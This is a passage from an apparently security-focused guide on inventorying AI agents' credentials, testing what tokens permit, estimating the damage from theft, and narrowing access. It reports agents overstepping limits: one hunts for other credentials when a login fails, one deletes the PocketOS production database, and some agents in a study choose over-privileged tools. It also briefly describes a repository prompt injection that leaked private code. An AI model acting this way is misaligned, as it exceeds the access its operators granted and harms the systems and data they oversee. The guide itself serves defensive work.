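A list for one agent can't show which of its credentials other agents also use. If six agents use the same API key, an attacker who takes over any one of them may get the key, and revoking it stops all six. The company should keep one register, with a row for each credential and a column for the agents that can reach it, and fill it in one agent at a time.

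A shorter inventory of the agents helps a company choose which to examine next. OpenAI recommends recording each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. This takes much less work than a credential search, so a company can do it early for every agent.

### How an incomplete list shows itself

The most obvious sign of an incomplete list is that it contains only granted credentials. For an agent that can run commands on a developer's laptop, this almost certainly means that nobody searched for others the agent can reach. A connector with no credential beside it, or a row with no owner, is also a sign that the list is unfinished.

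Other gaps show up only when the team compares the list with what the agent actually does. A service's log may show the agent using a token that isn't on the list, or the agent may still have access to a service after someone revokes the only credential listed for it.

A team can also recreate the start of the PocketOS incident. It would set up a copy of the agent's environment that can't reach any real service, replace every real secret in it with a fake one, and give the agent a task with a login that doesn't work. Some agents will stop and ask for help. If the agent looks for another credential instead, the team can read its log to see where it looked, then check whether the real versions of those files are on the list.

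## Finding out what each token permits

The empty column in the inventory is for each credential's effective permission. A token's label or purpose can be a poor guide to this, as PocketOS learned from the token it had made for managing domains. A team can fill in the column by reading the rules, using the provider's simulator or analyser, or querying the service with the token. Each method misses things, so the most dangerous permissions are worth checking with two methods.

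### Why labels mislead

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to read one GitHub repository, and gives it a classic personal access token (the older of GitHub's two kinds) with the `repo` scope. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` grants read and write access to code in public and private repositories. It also lets the holder manage some organisation resources, such as team memberships. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a classic token works on every repository its owner can access. In *TruffleHog Now Analyzes Permissions Of API Keys and Passwords*, Ayrey of Truffle Security, which makes secret scanners, notes that a senior developer may have built up access to hundreds of repositories over a decade.

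A label can also overstate what a token can do. GitHub never lets a token do more than the person who created it can do, so the `admin:org` scope gives no administrative access unless that person is an owner of the organisation. If the person later becomes an owner, the token becomes much more dangerous while its label stays the same, so the team has to check the person's access as well as the token's scopes.

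Some services don't offer permissions as narrow as the task requires. An OAuth app can't get read-only access to source code on GitHub, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. Avisi Apps' *Github OAuth scopes* explains that the company's Confluence add-on only needs to read code but has to request `repo`, which includes write access. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can be read-only and limited to chosen repositories, but they can't yet do everything, such as work across several organisations at once. The write access still belongs in the column, as with Cronofy and calendar deletion.

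On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a user's key carries the permissions in the user's own policies and in the policies of the user's groups. The user may also be able to assume roles, which are sets of permissions taken on temporarily. *Introducing TruffleHog AWS Analyze* shows a leaked key that can assume a deployment role and, from there, a role that allows every action on every resource. Someone who read only the user's own policies could easily miss this access.

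### Reading the policy and the documentation

Reading is the safest method because nobody has to use the credential. It works for deletions and payments, which nobody would want to try for real, and it can reveal permissions that a tester wouldn't think to ask about, such as the access to team memberships that `repo` includes.

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, a user can generally do anything that either the user's policies or the resource's own policy allows. So a key whose user's policies allow only reading from a storage bucket can still delete files from it if the bucket's policy lets that user delete them. But a permissions boundary limits what a user's policies can grant, organisation-wide policies limit whole accounts, and an explicit denial overrides any permission.

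For some kinds of identity, AWS lets a resource's policy permit an action even if the boundary doesn't allow it, as long as the boundary doesn't explicitly deny it. A careful person can work all this out for one user and one bucket, but will probably make mistakes with dozens.

Documentation can also be wrong. Microsoft documented a role called Agent ID Administrator as covering only agent-related objects. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that someone with the role could also take over other service principals, the identities that software uses in Microsoft's login system. Documentation also goes out of date. *How do I use the IAM policy simulator to test IAM policies*, on AWS's help site re:Post, lists organisation-wide policies with conditions among the things that the simulator can't test, while AWS's main guide to the simulator lists them among the things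 it can. If the documentation is the only evidence that a token can't do something dangerous, the team should look for a second source.

### Using the provider's simulator or analyser

AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes a tool that checks, without sending a request, whether AWS would allow it. The tester picks a user or role, an action such as deleting a bucket, and a resource. The simulator returns "allowed" or "denied" and usually identifies the policy responsible.

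Some policies depend on circumstances, such as the network address a request comes from, and the tester has to supply these. The leaked-credential test should use the thief's circumstances rather than the agent's. It makes sense to run the simulation with both an outside address and the address of the agent's machine, since malware on that machine would send requests from there.

The simulator doesn't cover resource control policies, a kind of organisation-wide limit. Its results can also differ from what AWS does when one role assumes another, so the tester should simulate each role separately. AWS recommends checking the results against the live environment.

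A team that knows which data it most needs to protect can start from that data instead. AWS (2025) added a feature to its IAM Access Analyzer that lists every user and role in an organisation with access to a chosen storage bucket or database, taking resource control policies into account. The feature covers only some kinds of resource. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, AWS charges for it, but findings about access from outside the organisation are free.

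Google splits the work between two tools. The first, Policy Analyzer, can list what an identity has access to, according to Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer overview*. If the tester uses the command line or the API, the list can include access the identity could gain by impersonating a service account. The tool also accepts agents' identities, according to Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*. But it checks only policies that allow access, so it will report a permission even if another policy blocks it. It also ignores the access lists on storage buckets, so it may miss permissions granted there.

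The second tool, Policy Troubleshooter, checks whether one identity has one permission on one resource. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions*, it also accounts for policies that block access. A team can get a broad list from Policy Analyzer, then check the worst entries with Policy Troubleshooter. The first 20 Policy Analyzer queries each day are free, which is probably enough for one agent.

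These tools are the best choice for cloud credentials, but each covers only its own provider's permissions, so they can't assess a chat or payroll token. The tester also needs enough access to see the relevant policies. Someone who finds an unidentified key in an old script needs to know whose it is before using these tools.

### Querying the service with the token

Sending requests with the token shows how the service responds to it, even if nobody remembers who created the token. A good first request identifies the token's holder. AWS's *GetCallerIdentity* call returns the account and the user or role behind a key. It needs no permission and works even if an administrator has tried to block it. GitHub lists a classic token's scopes in `X-OAuth-Scopes`, a header sent with the response.

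Google Cloud offers a call that reports which of a given list of permissions the caller has. In the example in *Test permissions for custom user interfaces*, the caller asks whether it may view a project and whether it may delete it, and Google returns only the permission to view. The tester learns that the credential can't delete the project, without having to attempt a deletion. However, Google Cloud warns on the reference page for one version of this call that the call may "fail open", which means it could report permissions the caller doesn't have.

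Truffle Security's tool, TruffleHog Analyze, automates queries of this kind. Ayrey describes three techniques:

- It reads response headers and checks API endpoints to work out the token's scopes.
- It makes calls that change nothing, and notes which ones succeed.
- For actions that would change something, it sends a deliberately malformed request and looks at the error.

To test whether a token can create projects, a tester can send a malformed request, such as one that leaves out the required project name. If the service replies that the token lacks permission, the token can't create projects. If it replies that the name is missing, the request has probably passed the permission check, so the token can probably create projects.

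This works only if the service checks permissions before it checks the contents of the request. The request could also create a real project if the service fills in a default name, so a team writing its own malformed requests should try them on a test account first.

At launch, TruffleHog Analyze supported about 30 of the more than 800 types of key that TruffleHog can detect, so a team will still have to write queries for many services. One version is free and open source. According to Truffle Security's *Analyze secrets*, only paying customers can use the version that connects to their AWS or Google account to examine keys.

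*Why TruffleHog Analyze is a Game-Changer for Security Teams* (Leon, 2024) gives an example of why it's worth querying a token that its owner thinks is harmless. Leon had found a company's tokens in a public GitHub repository. Someone had already reported them, but the company had closed the report because it saw no demonstrated impact. With permission, Leon ran TruffleHog Analyze on one token and found that it gave access to the company's internal Slack workspace. The company revoked it immediately. This account comes from the tool's maker, but a team running a leaked-credential test could easily make the same mistake as the company, because the first person it asks about a token is often the developer who created it.

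### What leaked keys could open

Truffle Security also scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and training data. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. These included 3,343 AWS keys, 907 (27%) of which could list storage buckets.

Those buckets held at least 51.7 terabytes of apparently private data. Ayrey's team got this figure by checking the settings and sizes of buckets in the largest accounts and counting those set to block public access. The team didn't list or open any files, so the figure doesn't show how much of the data a thief could have read.

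The other 2,436 AWS keys might still be dangerous. AWS grants permissions separately, so a key that can't list buckets might still be able to delete one or start expensive servers. Permissions also varied among the 349 live GitHub personal access tokens in the scan, of which 223 had full write access to repositories and 112 had the `admin:org` scope. The type of credential an agent holds is therefore not enough to fill in the column.

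Truffle Security sells tools for this problem and benefits from alarming numbers. Its counts also vary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* reports that another of the company's studies found 8,482 live AWS keys on Hugging Face. Freely reports that 84% of the leaked AWS keys the company could examine closely had full administrator access. This may overestimate the share among all leaked keys, because a powerful key is more likely to have permission to look up its own policies. These keys also aren't a random sample of the keys agents hold. The figures are a good reason to check a key's permissions, but a company can't use them to predict what it will find.

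### One credential for many agents

Sometimes a credential's permissions are spread over many identities. Microsoft Entra, which many companies use to manage logins, lets them give agents identities separate from those of employees. A company creates each agent identity from a blueprint, a template that also holds the credential for every agent made from it. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, an organisation's own area within Entra.

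Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), published in June, explains how an agent signs in:

1. The agent's software sends Entra the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent it wants to act as.
2. Entra returns an intermediate token.
3. The software exchanges this for a token in the agent's name, which it can use with services such as Microsoft's API for mail and files.

The same credential works for any agent made from the blueprint, so anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as all of those agents and use all of their permissions. This includes agents in other organisations that use the blueprint. In a later post, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated such an attack, using control of one organisation's blueprint to access a privileged agent in another.

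Suppose a company has made 30 agents from one blueprint, and 29 of them only read calendars. The other has the Exchange Administrator role, which lets it manage the company's email system. A team running the test on a calendar agent should record the blueprint's credential as one that can manage the company's email system. The team should also list the employees and agents that can add credentials to the blueprint, since a thief who took over one of them could add a credential and get the same access.

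Looking up a single agent in Entra can also understate its permissions. An agent can inherit permissions to act for users from its blueprint, and Entra applies these when it issues a token but doesn't show them on the agent's identity. The team has to check the blueprint as well.

Microsoft limits the damage somewhat by barring agents from certain very powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, as Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) also notes. Agents can still have roles such as Exchange Administrator and Global Reader. Nobody can add a credential directly to an individual agent identity, which leaves attackers fewer places to try adding one. Datadog sells security monitoring, but its main point follows from how sign-in works, not from how common such attacks are.

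### Testing without causing harm

A careless test can delete data, lock out the agent or leak the token. A team should follow these rules:

- Get permission from the credential's owner and from whoever is responsible for the system it opens. For an outside service, check its terms on security testing too.
- Tell the people who monitor for intrusions when the test will happen. Otherwise they may mistake it for an attack and revoke the token.
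- Make only calls that change nothing. Use documentation or a simulator for deletions, payments and messages, or try them with an equivalent token on a test account.
- Ask for names, counts and sizes instead of contents. Ayrey's team measured databases without reading any of their rows. (The owners of the leaked keys can hardly have agreed to this in advance, so the scan isn't a model for getting permission.)
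- Keep secrets out of logs. A token typed directly into a command may stay in the terminal's history, so it's better to use a hidden prompt. As with the search for credentials, a person should run the queries, not the agent.
- Keep a record of the calls. TruffleHog Analyze can write one to a file, according to Truffle Security's *Self-discovery analyzers*. Check any such file for secrets before sharing it.

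### Signs of a wrong answer

An error message is weak evidence that a token is harmless. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* lists several responses that a tester could misread, and the cloud providers' tools can mislead in similar ways.

| Sign | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub replies "404 Not Found" for a private repository that exists | The token lacks access or has expired, or the address has a typo; GitHub gives this reply to avoid confirming that private repositories exist | Check that the token still works, then check the address |
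| A list from GitHub has exactly 30 entries | GitHub sent only the first page of results | Request the remaining pages |
| GitHub starts replying "403 Forbidden" after many requests | The tester has reached the limit on requests | Stop and wait; continuing could get the integration banned |
| Google returns an empty list of permissions | The resource may not exist, perhaps because of a mistyped name | Repeat the call with a resource the agent is known to use |
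| Google's Policy Troubleshooter returns "Unknown" | The tester can't see one of the policies | Ask an administrator to run it |
| AWS's simulator denies something the agent does every day | The tester left out a circumstance or the resource's policy | Supply it and run the simulation again |
| Two methods disagree | One of them ignores a type of policy, or a policy has changed | Find the reason before accepting the safer answer |

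The tester should check the chosen method against a request that is known to work. If the agent reads a certain file every morning, the method should show that the token permits reading it. If it doesn't, the tester can't trust the method when it shows that the token can't delete the file.

The column should describe actions in plain words. For the coding agent's GitHub token, it might read, "Can read and change code in 140 repositories and manage team memberships. Can't delete a repository, which needs a different scope." If the team can't tell whether a token has a dangerous permission, it should assume the token does and mark the entry as unconfirmed.

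Each entry also needs a date and the method used. GitHub lets users edit an OAuth token's scopes after granting them, and a provider can expand an old key's access, as happened with Google API keys.

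## Estimating the damage from a stolen token

Once the team knows what each token permits, it has to find out what information the token exposes and how much a thief could do before someone stopped them. For example, a token that can read support cases might expose a few hundred complaints about late deliveries, or a few hundred passwords that customers pasted in while asking for help.

### Seven questions for each token

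| What could a thief... | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read? | The kinds of records, and roughly how many | The whole mailbox of the calendar assistant's user |
| Change? | What depends on the thing being correct | Code that the company deploys automatically |
| Destroy? | What the team could restore, and how old the copy would be | PocketOS's production database |
| Spend? | The highest daily amount the service would allow | Calls to an expensive AI model |
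| Send in someone's name? | Whose name, and who would believe it | A payment request from the finance director's address |
| Use to stay in? | Any way back that would outlast the token | A new guest account |
| Use to get further? | Other credentials the thief could read, create or reset | Password-reset links arriving in the mailbox |

The last two are easy to miss because neither is a loss in itself. But they decide whether revoking the token ends the incident.

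OpenAI also tells companies to ask which outcomes would be irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. These are worth marking beside the answers. A thief who deletes 10,000 invoices causes an obvious crisis, while one who changes the bank details on ten of them may go unnoticed until suppliers complain.

### Harm done at once and harm that grows

Some harm takes only seconds or minutes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and in August 2025 a thief exported the text of support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in just over three minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). For harm this fast, the team should assume that nobody will intervene and record the full possible damage. A token that expires after an hour still gives a thief time for about 17 exports of that length.

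Some harm builds up for as long as the token works. A thief can keep running up a bill or reading each day's new mail. Many tokens allow both one-off and ongoing harm. Someone who steals the calendar assistant's token can copy years of old mail on the first day, then read new messages as they arrive.

For the daily kind, the estimate is a short calculation:

**loss = daily rate × exposure window**

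**exposure window = time to expiry, or time to detect + time to revoke, whichever is shorter**

All these times start from the theft, except the time to revoke, which starts when someone notices the theft. If the thief also gets a refresh token, the estimate should use that token's expiry date. It should use the service's enforced spending cap as the rate if the cap is lower than the rate the thief could otherwise reach.

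A spending cap limits the damage only if the thief can't remove it. Palo Alto Networks, whose incident responders have handled thefts of AI keys, warns that attackers with privileged developer accounts can remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts. Revoking the stolen credential also doesn't end the thief's access if they have created a second one.

### METR's three weeks

The theft from METR in March 2026 shows how much the window matters. A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to admit only people who signed in through Google. An AI had written most of the app on the server, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the sign-in requirement. The server stayed open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for words related to AI agents.

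After getting the API key from an agent, the attacker used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. That is an average of roughly $28,600 a day:

**$28,600 a day × 21 days ≈ $600,000**

At the same rate, a key that expired after seven days would have limited the loss to about $200,000. If someone had revoked the key within two days, the loss would have been about $57,000. A spending cap of $1,000 a day would have limited the loss to $21,000 over the full three weeks.

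At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key, and because the AI company had given it the credits for free, there was no bill to limit use either. The $600,000 is therefore the value of what the attacker used, not money METR paid.

Nobody noticed because METR runs large evaluations of AI models, so heavy use was normal, and its staff were used to strange errors about exceeding rate limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard also didn't show all users the data on requests that had hit those limits. MSSP Alert reports a more general difficulty that researchers at the security company Sysdig described in 2024: stolen access to a model produces only calls to the model, which look the same as legitimate use. A team estimating how long it would take to detect a theft should therefore ask how unusual the thief's activity would look next to the agent's.

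The attacker also added an SSH key to the server so that they could return. If METR had replaced only the API key and left the server running, the attacker could have logged back in and stolen the new API key. METR instead stopped the server, replaced every credential on it, revoked all the researcher's access and wiped their laptop.

The theft could have been much worse. METR divides its data and credentials into four categories: published material, access to public models, access to sensitive models, and highly sensitive business information. The third category includes keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards. The researcher had no access to the third or fourth category, and the stolen key worked only for models that anyone can pay to use. With a key for an unreleased model, the attacker might have exposed a partner company's secrets, a loss that can't be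 estimated with a daily rate.

METR (2026) had described some of these barriers in February, including a private network and an internal proxy that checks a token on each request for a model. They probably helped little with this key, because the attacker could use it from outside. The harm was limited by which key the researcher had.

Such a separation works only if everything is in the right category. In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database that was meant to hold only data about non-sensitive models, and found that it also held some sensitive data. METR believes that no attacker reached this data. Anyone answering the "read" question should check what a database actually contains, because this may differ from what was intended.

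### A $14,000 day

An account's usual spending doesn't limit how much an attacker can charge to it. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. The agency received a $14,000 charge in a single day, at least 28,000 times its usual daily spending.

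The agency had used the keys to experiment with a chatbot on Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and expected a bill under $100. But the keys had full access to Bedrock, and AWS had made all models available by default. The agent's own usage therefore has almost no bearing on how much an attacker could spend, and the team should answer the "spend" question by multiplying the price of the most expensive model the key can call by the service's usage limit.

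Other thefts give a sense of plausible rates. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports on three developers in Mexico who were charged that sum over two days in February 2026. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and totals of up to $1 million, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. ("LLMjacking" is the use of stolen access to language models, often to resell it.)

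| Case | Loss | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 | Three weeks | $28,600 |
| The agency | $14,000 | One day | $14,000 |
| The developers in Mexico | About $82,000 | Two days | $41,000 |
| Mandiant's worst reported day | Over $100,000 | One day | Over $100,000 |

METR's daily rate was about twice the agency's, but its window was 21 times as long, so its loss was about 43 times as large. The developers in Mexico lost money faster than METR did, but over a much shorter period. These cases made the news or needed professional investigators, so they are more useful as bad cases to plan for than as averages.

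The thief will probably start using the token soon after stealing it. Palo Alto Networks has seen attackers plug stolen credentials into a resale service within minutes. InfoQ points out that AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old, and AWS's budget alerts rely on the same data. A company that depends on those alerts should allow at least a day for detection in the formula. At Mandiant's rate, that day alone costs $100,000. The company can run a drill to replace this guess with a measured time.

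Refunds are best left out of the estimate, because Palo Alto Networks finds that victims generally have little chance of recovering the money. InfoQ also describes an operator whose agent ran up $6,531.30 on AWS, without any theft, before the operator noticed a day later. AWS reduced that bill to $1,894, but Google had not offered the developers in Mexico a reduction when Maruccia wrote about them.

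### Where the Drift tokens led

A thief's spending is fairly easy to estimate because it appears on a bill. The August 2025 theft from Salesloft was harder to assess because the thief mostly wanted to use the first set of tokens to gain further access.

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

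The thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). They downloaded material from its code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft didn't explain in its September update how the thief got into either system or why the tokens were in AWS.

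*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, gives the fullest early account of what followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Some queries counted accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and others retrieved details of users and cases. The thief then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thief mainly wanted credentials. The thief deleted the query jobs to hide the activity, but the logs survived.

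On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but this estimate covered only the tokens that investigators had already seen the thief use. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

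The number of victims is uncertain. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". When The Hacker News reported on the theft in September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. The figure of 700 is the useful one for the leaked-credential test, because the test assesses what an attacker could do. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thief access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. If Salesloft had run the test beforehand, the row for that token should have included all of those organisations.

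Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, reported that the thief first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent parts of the next few days studying the data, and ran the three-minute export on 17 August. Cloudflare learned of the theft through another company's warning on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. Detection therefore took longer than the thief needed to steal the data.

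Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some had done so. It searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Mandiant had also seen no further use of the stolen credentials when CyberScoop published its August report. So there is strong evidence that the thief was looking for a way to carry out further attacks, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded.

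### Tracing a chain

A team can trace a chain like this before a theft. The team starts with one token and asks, for each system the token opens, which credentials a thief could read there and which other systems trust that system.

To find other credentials in the data a token can reach, the team can search as the Drift thief did. Larsen and colleagues suggest searching Salesforce for "AKIA", the prefix of long-term AWS key identifiers, as well as Snowflake's web address, words such as "password" and "secret", and the addresses of the company's own login pages. Cloudflare wrote tools to find likely tokens in its case text after the theft, but a team can run the same kind of search before one happens.

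A stolen token can also give a thief access to other systems without exposing another credential, and this access takes more thought to identify. A build system may run whatever code is in a repository, so permission to change that code can give a thief the build system's access. Similarly, a thief who can read a calendar assistant's mailbox may be able to use password-reset links to get into other accounts.

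Each new credential or system goes on the diagram with an arrow from the one that led to it. Seen from Cloudflare, the Drift chain has three links:

1. The Drift token opens Cloudflare's Salesforce account.
2. The support cases there contain customers' Cloudflare API tokens.
3. Those tokens open whatever each customer allowed them to.

The team then puts the seven questions to each new credential. It's reasonable to stop following a branch when one of these is true:

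- **The credential is already on the diagram.** Add the arrow and move on.
- **The thief would already have full control.** If a token leads to an administrator role for the whole cloud account, finding another route to one of the account's databases adds nothing.
- **The next system belongs to someone else.** Cloudflare could count its customers' tokens and replace them, but it would need the customers' permission to explore what was behind them. The team should write down how many outsiders are affected and how to reach them.
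- **The thief would need another person's decision.** OpenAI uses "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The same limit works for a thief, provided that the service itself enforces the decision.
- **The next step is a guess.** "An engineer might reuse this password" is worth a note marked "unconfirmed", but not another five arrows.

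Length alone is a bad reason to stop tracing an attack before the fourth or fifth step, because attackers increasingly have agents to do the tedious work. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Their agents then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside the victims' organisations.

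A long chain can still be less likely to succeed than a short one, since any link may fail. On 9 August, the Drift thief tested a Cloudflare customer's token, but it was invalid. An unlikely chain, like a credential that is unlikely to leak, can move down the list but should stay on it.

### Tokens in combination

Some damage requires two tokens, neither of which gives access to the other. Suppose one can delete the production database and another can delete the backups. A thief with only the first can cause an outage, but the company can restore the data from the backups. If only the backups are deleted, the company may hardly notice until it next needs one. A thief with both tokens can destroy the data permanently. If the team gives each token its own row and never considers them together, it will rate both too low.

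Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, creates tickets in Jira and sends Slack messages to the engineers on call. Someone with all four credentials could study a real fault, open a convincing ticket about it, and then ask the engineer on call to run a "fix", even though none of the agent's jobs sounds alarming.

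An agent with 20 credentials has 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations, too many to check one by one. Extra credentials never reduce what a thief can do, because the thief can ignore them. The team can therefore start with the full set and ask what someone holding everything could do that isn't already in a single token's row or chain. If the answer is nothing, no smaller combination can add anything either. If there is something, such as destroying the data and the backups together, the team can work backwards to the fewest tokens it requires.

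This relies on people thinking of the bad outcome, so a quick check of pairs of credentials is still worthwhile. Credentials that give the same access can count as one. If the 20 credentials fall into six groups, there are only 15 pairs to discuss, which should fit in a meeting.

The first pairs to discuss are those in which one token lets an attacker remove a safeguard on the other. If an attacker can use one token to raise a spending cap, a stolen model key can cost more. Access to sign-in codes in a mailbox makes a stolen password more useful, and the ability to delete logs makes the misuse of almost any other credential take longer to detect.

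The opposite mistake is to add up losses that overlap. Two keys for the same database don't double the number of records a thief can steal, and a thief with ten model keys that share one account's usage limit can't spend ten times that limit. The estimate for the whole agent should count each record and each dollar once.

The damage also depends on how much access is stored in one place. LiteLLM is a gateway that holds API keys for many AI services so that a company's software can use them all through one connection. Hartman reports that attackers compromised it in March 2026 and stole cloud credentials, SSH keys, model keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. For a tool like this, it is realistic to start by assuming that every key was stolen, because the thief gets them together.

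### What a risk score can and can't do

Some teams with dozens of rows will want a single number for each token. Spinov's *Blast Radius of an AI Agent's API Key* includes a short script that produces one. The script rates a key's scope, isolation (whether development and production share it), lifetime and revocability from 0 to 25 each, with higher numbers meaning more danger.

Spinov describes the score as scope × isolation × lifetime × revocability, but the script adds the four numbers. Multiplying and adding give very different results. The first three rows below use ratings from Spinov's invented test data, and the last is a hypothetical token with middling ratings.

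| Token | Four ratings | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived maps key | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 14 | 144 |
| Broad AI key with no expiry or revocation | 25, 3, 25, 25 | 78 | 46,875 |
| Database token modelled on the PocketOS case | 25, 25, 25, 16 | 91 | 250,000 |
| Hypothetical token | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 60 | 50,625 |

The database token is about 6.5 times as dangerous as the maps key by addition and more than 1,700 times as dangerous by multiplication. Neither figure measures anything a company could lose. The choice of method can also change the order, since the hypothetical token ranks below the broad AI key by addition but above it by multiplication.

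The script also has no rating for spending, the value of the data or the time to detect a theft. The theft of a key like METR's could cost $600,000, but the key would score 35 out of 100 if it only called public models (4 points), served one environment (3), never expired (25) and was easy for its owner to revoke (3).

The scope rating can also be wrong, because it depends partly on words such as "admin" and "full" in the scope's name. GitHub's `repo` scope contains none of them, so the script would rate a token with that scope as narrow, at 4 out of 25, unless someone separately enters the destructive actions the scope allows.

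Spinov acknowledges much of this, calling the weights opinions and the score a way to decide which keys to restrict first. The score seems useful for that purpose, since a company with 300 keys and no estimates could use it for a rough sort that will probably put the worst keys near the top. The four ratings are more informative than the total because they show why a key ranks where it does.

Damage scores can mislead people who treat them as measurements. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* gives OpenAI's browser agent a blast radius of 4.63. The two decimal places suggest a precision that is hard to believe for any agent, especially one whose reach depends on which accounts its user connects. A user who has connected an empty Google Drive faces less damage than one who has connected a law firm's files.

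In the final estimate, it is better to give each kind of damage in its own units. A row might read, "At once: 40,000 customer records, can't be undone. Per day: up to $5,000. Window: eight days. Leads to: the build system." The spending could reach $40,000, which the team can put in a broad band, such as $10,000 to $100,000, because the rate and the window are both rough. The records should stay a separate entry because converting them to dollars would require a price per record, and whoever chose that price would largely determine the token's rank.

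## Choosing what to change

For each token, the team must now decide whether to change something or accept the risk. The eight remedies below are listed in the order worth trying. The early ones remove potential damage outright and usually take little effort, while most of the later ones need new software, support from the service or a person's attention. The team can stop once the remaining damage is acceptable, and few tokens will need all eight.

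| Remedy | Damage it reduces | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the credential | All of it | The agent can't do that job | A forgotten copy still works |
| Narrow its permissions | Whatever the removed permissions allowed | Some tasks fail until someone adjusts the token | Someone widens it again to fix a failing task |
| Split it into several tokens | The damage from stealing one | More credentials to look after | The thief finds them all in one place |
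| Cap spending | The size of the bill | Work stops at the cap | The thief can raise the cap, or it was only an alert |
| Shorten its life | Harm that builds up over days | Renewal has to work automatically | The thief also gets the refresh token, or needs only seconds |
| Bind it to a key, machine or network | Use from anywhere else | The service has to support it | The attacker works from the agent's own machine |
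| Keep it in a broker | Theft from the agent's environment | Another system to run | Someone breaks into the broker |
| Require approval at the service | The actions that need approval | People's time | The approver says yes to everything |

### Removing and narrowing access

Removing a credential means revoking it, not just deleting a copy. If the agent rarely needs the credential, a person can do the task that requires it instead. PocketOS needed its Railway token only when someone added or removed a domain, so an employee could have created a token each time and revoked it afterwards.

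If the agent does need access, the next option is to narrow that access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic token and the `repo` scope. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A fine-grained token for reading that repository would be enough. It would also have blocked a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code.

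But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access to the code. If the agent keeps failing for lack of access, someone will probably give it a broad token to end the complaints. With a GitHub App, which is GitHub's way of giving software its own access, a company can give the agent a different token for each task. Each token lasts an hour and can be limited to specific repositories and permissions.

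Some products let administrators remove single actions from a connector. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes this control in Anthropic's enterprise products, where a company can let an agent search but never delete. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends removing whichever action a company fears most. Removing an action prevents many mistakes by the agent, but it doesn't stop someone who steals the connector's token if that token still permits the action. Clinton also warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may find another way to perform the removed action.

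### Why an instruction is a poor substitute

Leaving the permissions alone and telling the agent not to use them looks unwise. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a finding that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

The finding comes from Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario in their simulation had a task and six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with much broader ones. Any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and the agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted it as a failure if the agent used a broader tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

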